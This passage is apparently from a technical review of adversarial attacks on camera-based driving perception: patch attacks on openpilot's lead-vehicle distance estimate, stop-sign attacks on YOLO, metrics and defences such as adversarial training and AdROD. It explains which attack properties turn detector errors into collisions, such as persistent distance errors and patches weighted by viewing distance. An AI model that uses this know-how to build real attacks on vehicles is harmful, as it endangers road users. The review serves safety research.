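Without the patch, the car stopped about 4 metres behind the truck. When present, the patch affected the car's driving for almost 10 seconds, about four times as long as the longest of Zhou and colleagues' randomly timed attacks.

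During the two seconds in which openpilot detected the truck again, the estimated distance remained far too large, so the car slowed only a little. If the patch had only lowered the confidence, each renewed detection would have come with a roughly correct distance, and the car would probably have braked hard. Guo and colleagues found that changes in light and background affected the distance error less than they affected the confidence. If the patch had only raised the distance, the attack would have worked more slowly, because openpilot limits acceleration while it detects a lead vehicle.

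The published timeline covers one approach and does not include a collision rate, and the researchers call the results early. A later version, *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023), again reports a rear-end collision.

### Hidden stop signs that cars still obeyed

Attacks that fool YOLO in individual frames have often failed to change what a car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of published stop-sign attacks and detectors, covering YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, but they never caused the simulated car to drive past the stop line.

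The researchers printed the altered signs and filmed them from a road at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They used the films to calculate how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and randomly removed detections to match the measured rates. A tracker, a planner and a speed controller processed the remaining detections. The researchers ran each combination of speed and attack ten times.

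The attacks mostly worked at distances where they didn't affect braking. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of images, so the tracker had already registered the sign when the car had to brake.

Averaging over all distances also made the attacks look stronger than they were. The attack on YOLOv2 had the highest success rate of the five, at 71.2%. But YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so such a sign, scored the same way, would have had a success rate of about 66%.

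Occasional misses have so little effect because the tracker keeps an object until it has been missed several times in a row. One of the trackers that Wang and colleagues examined, from the driving software Apollo, deletes an object only after six consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of images and the misses are independent, the chance that any given six consecutive images are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the attack hides the sign in 98% of images, the chance is 89%. Another tracker deletes an object only after 40 consecutive misses, and even at the 98% rate, the chance that any given 40 consecutive images are all misses is 45%.

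Consecutive images in real traffic look much alike, so an attack that hides an object in one image will often hide it in the next. In Cao and colleagues' test, for example, YOLOv4-tiny missed a pedestrian for 2.3 seconds. Wang and colleagues removed detections at random, which may have made long gaps rarer than they would be on a road.

The result also depended on the car's tracker settings and how hard it braked. YOLOv5 was tested again at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking strengths. When the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, the attack caused no violations with either system's settings.

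### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. At constant speed, a car spends more time far from a sign than close to it, so the camera records many images of a small sign and few of a large one. If s is the sign's size in pixels, the number of images at each size is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally, while the new ones followed this distribution and concentrated on distances at which the detector can see the sign and the car can still stop.

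| Violations with the redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds at which the car didn't always stop even for a normal sign. The original attacks scored 0% in the other six cases. The 10% for YOLOv5 required an extra change to the patch.

Higher speeds made violations more likely because the car had to recognise the sign from farther away, where the patches worked better. Wu and colleagues tested a patch of this redesigned type in CARLA, varying the car's speed and how often it processed a new image. Speed affected missed stops most when the detector had no defence. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car programmed simply to brake once it detected a stop sign drove past an attacked sign at 85 km/h. At that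 speed, a car needs about 46 metres to stop, even when braking at 6 metres per second squared.

Pedestrians were an exception to the 0% result. Even without redesign, a published T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. The redesigned pattern raised the average to 82%. Wang and colleagues' study therefore shows that the share of images in which an attack works is a poor guide to whether the car will crash, not that attacks on detectors are harmless in general.

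Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with three complete driving systems in CARLA. They placed patches in the scene to stop the car or steer it out of its lane. The stopping attacks often worked across systems. Some steering attacks misled the network without steering the car out of its lane, because a controller or a rule based on satellite positioning overruled the network. Two of the systems, for example, steer towards the next point on the route if the network's planned path deviates too far from it. Such a rule can't correct a false following distance, because the route contains no information about the vehicle ahead.

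### Why the two kinds of attack had different effects

The openpilot attacks caused collisions because they produced an error in the same direction in image after image, which a tracker's filter can't remove. For example, a simple filter might process 20 images per second and move its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. A 15-metre error in a single image would shift the estimate by 1.5 metres, and the shift would then fade. If the same error persisted for one second, the estimate would be off by 13 metres.

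Responding to a stop sign is also easier than following a vehicle. The car needs to recognise the sign for long enough to start a track before the car reaches its braking distance. Because the sign doesn't move, a detection from a second ago is still useful. The gap to a lead vehicle changes all the time, so the car needs a correct distance throughout, and an old estimate can be dangerously out of date.

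A car can follow a patched truck for minutes but passes a stop sign only once, so the truck also gives the attacker more time. In Guo and colleagues' example, the patch was designed for short distances and became easier for the camera to see as the car approached. Zhou and colleagues' attack adapted the perturbation to every new image, which isn't possible with a printed sign.

Steady errors also occur in systems other than openpilot, and trackers don't always protect YOLO systems. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) notes that perturbations computed for YOLO may also affect trackers that rely on such detectors, where they can split a vehicle's track and create false tracks. If the system starts a new track after each break, it loses the history it uses to calculate closing speed.

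### What this means for ACC based on YOLO

No published closed-loop test appears to have combined an image attack, a distance estimate from YOLO boxes and an ACC controller. For the distance estimate, the closest work is *ShrinkBox*, the attack on YOLO's training data. In a preliminary example, a shrunken box caused a distance error of almost 8 metres. Shahzad and colleagues argue that this could delay or suppress a collision warning, but they didn't test it in a real or simulated moving car. In the worked example, a constant error of 8 metres would reduce the gap to zero at a speed of 5.3 metres per second, or 19 km/h.

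If a system calculates distance from box width, it would be hard to make it hit a steadily moving lead vehicle just by shrinking the box. At 25 metres per second and a headway of 1.5 seconds, the intended gap is 37.5 metres. At that distance, a car's box is 48 pixels wide in the example camera. To keep the ego vehicle from slowing as it closed in, the attack would have to hold the box at 48 pixels or less while the car's image grew. At 10 metres the car would be 180 pixels wide, and the box would cover only about 7% of the car's area in the image.

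If the box keeps at least half of the car's true width, the estimated distance is at most twice the true distance. The ACC system in the example would then settle at a headway of no less than 0.75 seconds. That headway is enough while the lead vehicle drives steadily, but it leaves very little time if the vehicle brakes hard. The error has no such limit if the detector loses the box altogether or is trained to output distance directly.

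## Why can a wrong distance be more dangerous than a wrong label?

An ACC system can follow a car safely even if the detector labels it a truck, because the speed controller uses distance and closing speed. An error in either directly changes the speed of the following car. But the label matters if the system uses it to calculate the distance or to decide whether the object is a vehicle.

### The speed controller doesn't use the label

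Openpilot 0.8.3 doesn't consider the type of vehicle ahead when it calculates the following distance. When both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second, it requires a gap of 49 metres. If the true gap is 49 metres and only the label is wrong, the following car keeps its speed. But if the distance estimate rises to 64 metres, the car speeds up to close the apparent extra 15 metres. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, errors of more than 10 metres triggered sudden acceleration.

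*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety requirement under which a predicted box must cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle and must not be farther away than the object. The label doesn't have to be correct, because a car should avoid hitting objects of any class.

Zhou and colleagues write that changing the lead vehicle's class or detection probability doesn't necessarily affect the speed planner enough to cause unsafe behaviour. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, since none of the image attacks they compared targeted a label. Supercombo would also have been a poor test case because its developers trained it mainly to find objects ahead rather than classify them.

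They also make the stronger claim that directly lowering the probability of a lead vehicle cannot change how ACC behaves. This conflicts with openpilot 0.8.3, which ignored a lead vehicle when the network's confidence fell below 0.5. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 would change nothing, but a drop to 0.4 would make openpilot ignore the vehicle.

A wrong distance can also look more plausible than a missing vehicle. If the box shrinks slightly, the detector still finds the vehicle in every image and its track continues. An error of 15 metres would make a car at 35 metres appear to be at 50, which is an ordinary following distance. But the error has to build up gradually, because no real vehicle jumps forward by several metres between two images.

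### mAP50 can miss a large distance error

Suppose a box shrinks around its centre until its width and height are both s times their true values. The smaller box lies entirely inside the true one, so the IoU is s². The width formula gives a distance of Z/s, where Z is the true distance, so

Z_est = Z / √IoU

If the predicted box has 71% of the true width and height, its IoU is 0.5, and mAP50 still counts it as correct. The distance estimated from it is 41% too long, so a car 40 metres away seems to be about 56 metres away.

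A stricter IoU threshold limits the distance error, but the limit also depends on how the box changes. The table shows the largest error each threshold allows for three kinds of change.

| Lowest accepted IoU | Width and height shrink equally | Only the width shrinks | Width and height grow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | +100% | −29% |
| 0.75 | +15% | +33% | −13% |
| 0.9 | +5% | +11% | −5% |

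Many studies also report the average score across IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This average would fall if an attack shrank every box, but it would also fall if the attack enlarged every box and so made the ego vehicle keep too large a gap.

If the detector draws a perfect box around a car but labels it a truck, mAP50 counts a missed car and a false truck. A system that takes the distance from the tyres or from a depth map would still estimate it correctly. The score would therefore fall for an error that ACC can tolerate, but not for one that adds 16 metres to a true distance of 40 metres.

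### When the label changes the distance

In a system that uses a preset width for each vehicle type, like the one by Shen and colleagues, a wrong label also causes a wrong distance. If the preset widths are 1.8 metres for a car and 2.5 metres for a truck, the system estimates that a car 40 metres away is 55.6 metres away when it is labelled "truck". This error is almost as large as the one caused by the shrunken box, even though the box here is correct.

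The size of the error depends on the ratio of the two widths. The next table adds assumed widths of 0.8 metres for a motorcycle and 0.5 metres for a person.

| Object 40 m ahead | Label | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | 55.6 m |
| Car | Person | 11.1 m |
| Truck | Car | 28.8 m |
| Motorcycle | Car | 90 m |
| Motorcycle | Truck | 125 m |

A motorcycle labeled "car" is more worrying than a car labeled "truck", because the estimate is 2.25 times the true distance. An ACC system set to a headway of 1.5 seconds would settle at 0.67 seconds behind the motorcycle and 1.08 seconds behind the car.

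A wrong label that stays the same scales every distance estimate by the same factor, so the estimated time to collision remains correct. But a label that switches back and forth affects both ACC and collision warnings. Suppose a car stays 40 metres ahead and its label changes from "truck" back to "car". If the filtered estimate falls from 55.6 to 40 metres over one second, the car seems to approach at 15.6 metres per second, and the estimated time to collision is about 2.6 seconds.

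A label outside the vehicle classes, such as "traffic light", can be worse because it can make the system lose the lead vehicle altogether.

### A missing vehicle can be worse than a moderate distance error

No published study appears to have compared wrong labels and wrong distances in the same ACC system. Two simulation studies compared the effects of distance errors and missing vehicles. A wrong label has the same effect as a missing vehicle when it causes the system to drop the vehicle ahead.

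Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested ACC and AEB with a simulated lidar. They introduced the errors that lidar attacks cause into the detector's output instead of recreating the attacks. A camera system could pass the same kinds of error to its controllers.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Lead vehicle disappears for more than 0.4 s on a highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
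| Distance 20% too long on a highway | Braking 0.5 s later on average; time to collision below 1 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Distance too short | 46.2% more emergency braking; average speed 8.1% lower in stop-and-go traffic |
| False vehicle appears on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, but no collisions |

Without errors, no highway run ended in a collision. When the lead vehicle disappeared and came back, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late.

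The distance error in Ganiuly and colleagues' study was fairly small, however. At a gap of 45 metres, a 20% error is 9 metres, while Zhou and colleagues measured an average error of about 15 metres on a real car. Ganiuly and colleagues show that briefly losing the lead vehicle can be worse than a moderate distance error, but not that it is worse than the errors the strongest attacks cause.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six kinds of perception error in 18,356 simulated runs. The ego vehicle had to cross a junction through gaps in traffic that had the right of way. Hiding one of the other vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. Multiplying all distances by a wrong factor raised the odds by 46%, but not statistically significantly (95% confidence interval: 0.68 to 2.74 times the normal odds).

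This is evidence against the claim that a wrong distance is generally more dangerous, but the test of distance errors was weak. Only about 500 runs tested them. In half of these, the software decided once, at the start, whether to introduce the error. The probability of introducing it ranged from 1 to 50%, so the error would have occurred in only about 45 of those 250 runs. The error was also equally likely to make other vehicles seem too near or too far, whereas an attacker would choose the more dangerous direction.

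Nascimento and colleagues also report that distance errors reduced the smallest gap to another vehicle by 1.52 metres, slightly more than the 1.42 metres for hidden vehicles. This comparison is doubtful. In the runs where the software decided only once, at the start, whether to introduce an error, the smallest gap across all error types was 1.73 metres below normal, although fewer than a fifth of those runs would have contained an error. To cause this difference alone, each error would have had to reduce the gap by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the normal average gap of 8.62 metres. Something else probably differed between these runs and the normal ones.

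A missed pedestrian is dangerous even if every distance estimate is correct. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision in which the driving software Apollo did not reliably detect a pedestrian until about half a second before impact. Even braking at 6 metres per second squared would reduce the car's speed by only 3 metres per second in that time. A car's response to a stop sign depends on the label, so an accurate distance doesn't help if the detector reads it as a different sign.

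### Too far is usually worse than too near

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2026) shows two wrong boxes for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU and position error, but one is too near and the other too far away. The box that is too far away is more dangerous because the software treats part of the space the truck occupies as free.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) calls overestimated distance "a grave safety concern" and requires a strict limit on it, so that the software can allow for the largest possible error. Under mAP50, an evenly shrunken box can count as correct even if it makes the distance estimate up to 41% too long. With errors that large, ACC would have to aim for a headway of 2.1 seconds to guarantee 1.5. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to collisions, puts distance errors that make a dangerous situation seem safe in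 the same group as missed objects, and those that make a safe situation seem dangerous in the same group as false alarms.

According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, underestimating the distance reduces performance but doesn't directly harm collision avoidance. This is true only of collisions with the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle brakes for no reason, the vehicle behind may hit it.

The danger depends on how long the ego vehicle brakes. Suppose it travels at 25 metres per second, another car follows 25 metres behind at the same speed, and that car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 9 metres before the other driver has slowed to the same speed. If the ego vehicle brakes to a stop, the cars collide even if both brake equally hard, because the other driver would need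 a gap of at least 37.5 metres to stop in time.

An estimate that is always too near can also hide an approaching collision. Suppose the true gap shrinks from 40 to 20 metres, but the system keeps estimating 15. Every estimate is shorter than the true gap, which is the safer error, but the estimated closing speed is zero. ACC would probably slow down because 15 metres is too close, but AEB based on time to collision would not react. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 study that their requirement covers individual images, so a wrong speed estimate can still lead to a collision when every distance is too short.

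### Which measurements would show the danger?

The safety score that Liao and colleagues use distinguishes boxes that are too near from those that are too far. They call it USC, short for uncompromising spatial constraints:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT is the share of the true box, as seen in the image, that the predicted box covers. ADR, the average distance ratio, divides the true distance by the predicted distance for the object's nearest point and its visible left and right corners, and counts any ratio above 1 as 1. The printed formula has a maximum where this description requires a minimum.

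In the earlier YOLO example, the box at 71% of its true size covers half of the true box and has a distance ratio of about 0.71, so its USC would be about 0.35. A box that is 41% too wide and too tall has the same IoU of 0.5, but its USC would be 1 because it covers the whole car and makes the car seem nearer.

The researchers compared several scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. NDS, the standard score of the nuScenes driving dataset, combines mAP with other measures such as position error. NDS-USC is the average of NDS and the mean USC score.

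| Score | Strength of correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Mean USC score | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Safety and accuracy scores together predicted collisions better than either did alone. USC can't replace an accuracy score, because a detector that placed every object directly in front of the car would get a perfect score. The results come from 3D detectors that weren't under adversarial attack, so the correlation could differ for an attacked YOLO system.

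Other metrics give more weight to dangerous objects. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe distance, and also accounts for how severe a collision would be. These weights make a missed lead vehicle count for more than a missed parked car. But a metric that counts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 as a detection still counts the shrunken box.

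A planner-based metric avoids this problem by running the car's motion planner once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, then comparing the two plans. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one such metric, PKL, which measures how far the planned paths diverge. A wrong label or distance affects the score only if it changes what the car would do.

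For attacks on YOLO-based ACC, four measurements would cover most of what mAP50 misses:

- **Signed distance error at each range.** This shows whether the lead vehicle seems too far away or too near. The spread matters as well as the average, because opposite errors can cancel.
- **Closing-speed error.** This reveals attacks that hide an approach, even when the distance error in a single image is small.
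- **Lead-selection errors.** These are images in which the system follows the wrong vehicle or none at all. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) gives a position error of about 1 metre as enough to put an object in the wrong lane.
- **Collisions in closed-loop tests.** These show whether the errors last long enough to matter once the car reacts to them.

The effect of an error also depends on which vehicle it involves. In the junction test by Nascimento and colleagues, hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter.

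Researchers could calculate the distance error from data that some attack studies already use. For example, Choi and Tian attacked YOLOv4 on KITTI, which includes measured distances. Their bounding boxes would have been enough to estimate each car's apparent distance before and after the attack.

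## Which defences make the distance estimate more robust?

Of the defences tested on distance estimates, adversarial training has the most convincing results. Chen and colleagues retrained Supercombo on attacked images, and the average shift in its estimate for cars within 20 metres fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres under Auto-PGD, their strongest attack. Retraining also adds no delay while driving. Two other methods did about as well at short range, but one caused large errors at long range and the other was far too slow. No published test appears to show whether any of these defences protects a distance calculated from a YOLO bounding box.

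The table gives the average shift in Supercombo's estimate with each defence (positive means farther away).

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.45 m | +8.49 m | +0.30 m | +0.14 m |
| Median blurring | +25.57 m | +2.20 m | −0.02 m | −1.89 m |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.87 m | +0.94 m | +1.66 m | −2.57 m |
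| Randomization | +5.04 m | −21.25 m | +4.51 m | −24.18 m |
| Training on mixed attacks | +5.84 m | +1.47 m | +0.25 m | −43.04 m |
| Diffusion restoration | +4.98 m | −3.77 m | −1.06 m | −5.27 m |

Chen and colleagues do not report distance errors for defended networks on unaltered images, but the errors in the noise columns are a rough substitute. Random noise hardly shifted the undefended network's average estimate, so most of the error in those columns probably comes from the defence itself.

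### Image filters

A filter changes every camera image before it reaches the network, to try to destroy the perturbation. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated extreme values but keeps most edges. Randomization resizes the image by a random amount, pads it or adds noise, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the network's inputs as the attacker planned.

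Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, but this doesn't reliably erase a small adversarial change. If the software keeps only 16 of the 256 brightness levels, neighbouring levels are 16 apart. A change of 8 then vanishes in about half of the pixels and doubles to 16 in the others, so the average change stays the same.

Within 20 metres, blurring removed about a quarter of the shift caused by Auto-PGD, and bit-depth reduction removed about a sixth. Both defences appear much more effective at 60 to 80 metres, partly because two errors cancel. Bit-depth reduction made cars at that range seem 2.57 metres nearer under noise alone, which offsets some of the attack's shift in the other direction. Auto-PGD still moved the estimate by about 3.5 metres compared with noise.

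Randomization removed most of the attack's effect but introduced an error of its own, which is almost the same under Auto-PGD as under noise. A car at 10 metres would seem to be at about 15, and a car at 70 metres at about 49. Chen and colleagues attribute the long-range error to the small number of pixels on a distant car, which random changes can easily spoil. The pattern would also fit a network that predicts a middling distance when the image is unclear.

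This error also distorts the closing speed. At 20 to 40 metres the average shift was close to zero, so a car that closed from 70 metres to 30 would seem to close from 49 to 30, which is 19 metres instead of 40. At a true closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 50 metres, the time to collision is 5 seconds, but the system would estimate about 8. The noise results suggest that this would also happen on an ordinary drive.

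Zhou and colleagues applied median smoothing, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression (which discards fine detail) and Gaussian noise to openpilot's images, each at several strengths, and measured how the car behaved. Strong compression and strong bit-depth reduction made their attack fail more often, but at those strengths the car also got into hazardous situations without any attack. At every setting that kept normal driving safe, the attack succeeded in 100% of runs. Gaussian noise and median smoothing never lowered the attack's success rate, and could also make normal driving unsafe.

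In Chen and colleagues' tests, median blurring reduced the average shift in estimated distance caused by CAP-Attack only from 29.62 to 25.55 metres when the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y the correct output, f_θ the network and L the loss. The inner step searches for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on that perturbed image, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

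Chen and colleagues retrained Supercombo on 9,600 attacked video frames. One version was trained on 2,400 frames each from Gaussian noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack. Within 20 metres, its distance estimate shifted by an average of 4.17 metres under FGSM and 4.89 under CAP-Attack, compared with 18.34 and 29.62 without the defence. Training on a single attack protected the model less evenly across attacks. Auto-PGD still shifted the estimate by 16.83 metres when the model was trained on FGSM alone.

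Surprisingly, training on random noise alone cut Auto-PGD's shift to 7.43 metres, probably because the attack wasn't updated for the retrained network. Chen and colleagues describe drawing test images from a stock of attacked images, which suggests that they computed the perturbations for the original network. Retraining changes the gradients, which makes old perturbations less effective. An attacker with a copy of the retrained network would compute new ones, and the shift could then be well above 5.84 metres.

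Chen and colleagues also conclude that mixed training harms accuracy at long range. Their evidence is a single cell in the table, −43.04 metres under Gaussian noise, which would put a car at 70 metres only 27 metres away. In the same range, the same network had average shifts of 0.16 metres under FGSM, 1.47 under Auto-PGD and 0.79 under CAP-Attack, all smaller than without the defence. If mixed training generally harmed accuracy at long range, the shifts under these three attacks should have increased too.

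A misprint or a few extreme frames could explain the outlier. Positive and negative errors may also have cancelled out in the three small averages, so some loss at long range remains possible. A test on unaltered images would have resolved this.

Adversarial training has also worked on depth networks, which some systems run beside YOLO. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) describes a method that needs no measured depths. The researchers place a simulated attacked object in a scene at random distances and angles, and train the network so that its depth map correctly converts one view of the scene into another. For an object with a tenth of its area perturbed, the mean depth error fell from 6.08 to 0.25 metres, compared with 1.18 metres after ordinary adversarial training with depth labels.

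The researchers report very little loss of normal performance. However, when Zhao and colleagues attacked a hardened depth network by Cheng and colleagues, they found that their patches had less effect than on the original network but that the hardened one made considerable errors on unaltered images. Even a robust depth network would solve only part of the problem in a YOLO system, because the detector must still find the car before the software can look up its depth.

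### Restoring the image with a diffusion model

Chen and colleagues used DiffPIR to repair attacked frames. DiffPIR is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a realistic image step by step. It alternates between removing some of the apparent noise and bringing the result closer to the received image, so that the repaired frame still shows the same scene.

Restoration reduced the short-range shift under Auto-PGD to 4.98 metres, the lowest of any defence in the table. With restoration, the shift was 6.60 metres under FGSM and 8.42 metres under CAP-Attack, and mixed training did better on both. Beyond 40 metres, restored images made cars seem about 3 to 5 metres too near, even when the original image contained only noise.

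DiffPIR is currently too slow to use while driving. It needed 1 to 2 seconds per frame, but openpilot processes 20 frames per second and so has 50 milliseconds for each. The simple filters took about 20 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 to 20 metres while DiffPIR repairs one image. Unless a tracker corrected for the delay, the distance estimate would be 10 to 20 metres too long, which is more than the average shift Auto-PGD causes when the vehicle ahead is over 20 metres away.

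*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports that a faster diffusion defence, DiffPure, takes about 200 milliseconds per frame, but calls it unsuitable for real-time driving. The study instead tested local gradient smoothing, a filter that dampens areas where brightness changes abruptly and takes about 10 milliseconds. After smoothing, the gradient in the patch region was still 10.3 times as strong as in its surroundings.

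Restoration can also fail against an attacker who expects it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists a 2024 attack on image classifiers that accounts for the diffusion step when computing the perturbation, and so lowers the accuracy the defence was meant to preserve. Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack on distance estimation. *DisPatch* (2025) applies diffusion to patches in object detection, where success means detecting the object again rather than estimating its distance.

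### The same defences on YOLOv8

The next table gives the mAP50 of Chen and colleagues' stop-sign detector with each defence.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49% | 72.65% | 95.09% | 88.97% |
| Median blurring | 94.64% | 85.49% | 98.84% | 89.54% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.17% | 74.04% | 93.82% | 88.97% |
| Randomization | 82.95% | 75.58% | 93.37% | 87.39% |
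| Training on mixed attacks | 90.57% | 88.63% | 87.90% | 81.95% |
| Diffusion restoration | 99.45% | 97.81% | 99.50% | 93.74% |

Defences that work well for stop-sign detection don't necessarily work well for distance estimation. Median blurring was the best of the simple filters for stop signs but left most of the short-range distance error in place. Mixed training did well on distance but lowered YOLOv8's stop-sign score by 7 points under both Auto-PGD and RP2. Training on RP2 alone was even worse, with a score of only 40.78% under FGSM, apparently because the network had adapted to one kind of pattern at the expense of others.

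Chen and colleagues tried one more defence on YOLOv8 only. Contrastive learning trains the network to describe two altered copies of an image in nearly the same way, and different images in different ways. Its loss for one image is

L = −log[ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

The vectors z and z′ are the network's internal descriptions of the two copies, and the vectors zₖ are those of other images. The function s measures similarity, and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when z becomes more similar to z′ and less similar to the vectors zₖ.

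When the network faced an attack it had not trained on, the defence raised mAP50 by only 3 to 10 points, to 76 to 80% under FGSM and 79 to 80% under noise. On unaltered images, mAP50 was above 99%. Chen and colleagues describe the performance under FGSM as strong, but recall fell from 61% without the defence to between 52 and 59% with it, so the detector missed more signs.

Contrastive learning trains the network to represent two altered copies of an image similarly, which teaches it to ignore the kinds of changes used in training. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't search for the change that causes the largest error. It might even make distance estimates worse if the two copies show a car at different sizes, because the network learns to treat those sizes as equivalent, although size is one of the main cues to distance.

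### Training YOLO to resist objectness attacks

In 2022, Choi and Tian developed a defence against their objectness attack on YOLOv4. For every training image, they computed three FGSM perturbations, one each from the objectness, localization and classification losses. They kept the one that raised the total loss most and trained the detector on both the original image and the perturbed copy. They also trained versions of the detector on perturbations from a single loss.

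They then attacked the objectness of each detector with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 4 levels.

| Training | mAP50 on KITTI | mAP50 on COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localization attacks | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification attacks | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Attacks on the total loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Worst of the three attacks | 42.26 | 34.77 |

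Training on objectness alone gave the largest gain on KITTI (21 points), while choosing the worst of three attacks gave the largest gain on COCO_traffic (12.6 points). On COCO_traffic, the advantage over attacking the total loss was 0.2 points, so the evidence that objectness plays a special role comes mainly from KITTI.

Even the best hardened detector scored more than 30 points below the 80.1 that normal YOLOv4 reached on unaltered KITTI images. Choi and Tian don't report how the hardened detectors performed on unaltered images, or whether their bounding boxes would give more accurate distance estimates.

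### AdROD: a detector that keeps changing

A hardened detector still gives the attacker a fixed target. AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, generates new detectors for each frame instead. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small changes to the weights of the small YOLO model:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ holds the original weights of one layer, and B and A are narrow matrices that the hypernetwork generates. Because B and A contain far fewer numbers than Θ, the hypernetwork needs about 10 million parameters instead of 635 million.

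The software uses the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels inside each 4-by-4 block. Each generated detector has learned to process images shuffled in its own way, while the shuffling breaks up a patch's pattern. Against a stop-sign patch, changing the weights alone lowered the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 61.3%, and shuffling with retraining lowered it to 49.8%. Combining the two lowered it to 19.5%. AdROD trains only on ordinary images, so it doesn't depend on examples of a particular attack.

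AdROD runs ten generated detectors on each image. A patch rarely fools all of them, so their objectness scores vary more for an attacked object than for an ordinary false detection. AdROD keeps the confident detections and the ten uncertain ones whose scores vary most, then merges them with the original detector's boxes.

| Defence | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, cars | mAP50 without attack |
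|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 91.3% | 56.2% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 89.5% | 53.7% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 52.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 61.4% | 53.9% |
| AdROD | 19.5% | 24.7% | 54.1% |

Adversarial training protected the object it was trained for as well as AdROD did, but it protected cars far less. Outdoors, AdROD reduced the success rate of the printed stop-sign patch described earlier to 2.5% over the whole approach. In the separate test at 20 kilometres per hour, it reduced the rate from 72% to 22% for one version of the patch and from 76% to 31% for the other.

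The full version, with all ten detectors, ran at 5.4 frames per second on an onboard computer, compared with 66.9 for plain YOLO. A second version tracks objects with the original detector and starts the others only when an object suddenly disappears for three frames. It averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack, still below openpilot's 20. The outdoor patch succeeded against it in 5.8% of frames.

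Unlike most of the defences above, AdROD has been tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Wu and colleagues let the attacker know everything except the random numbers in use. The best such patch succeeded in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed against plain YOLO. An attack that also tried to make the detectors agree did worse. These results are encouraging, but the attacks may not have been as strong as possible. A patch optimised against ten generated detectors at once fooled even plain YOLO in only about 22% of images, which suggests that the optimisation did not work well.

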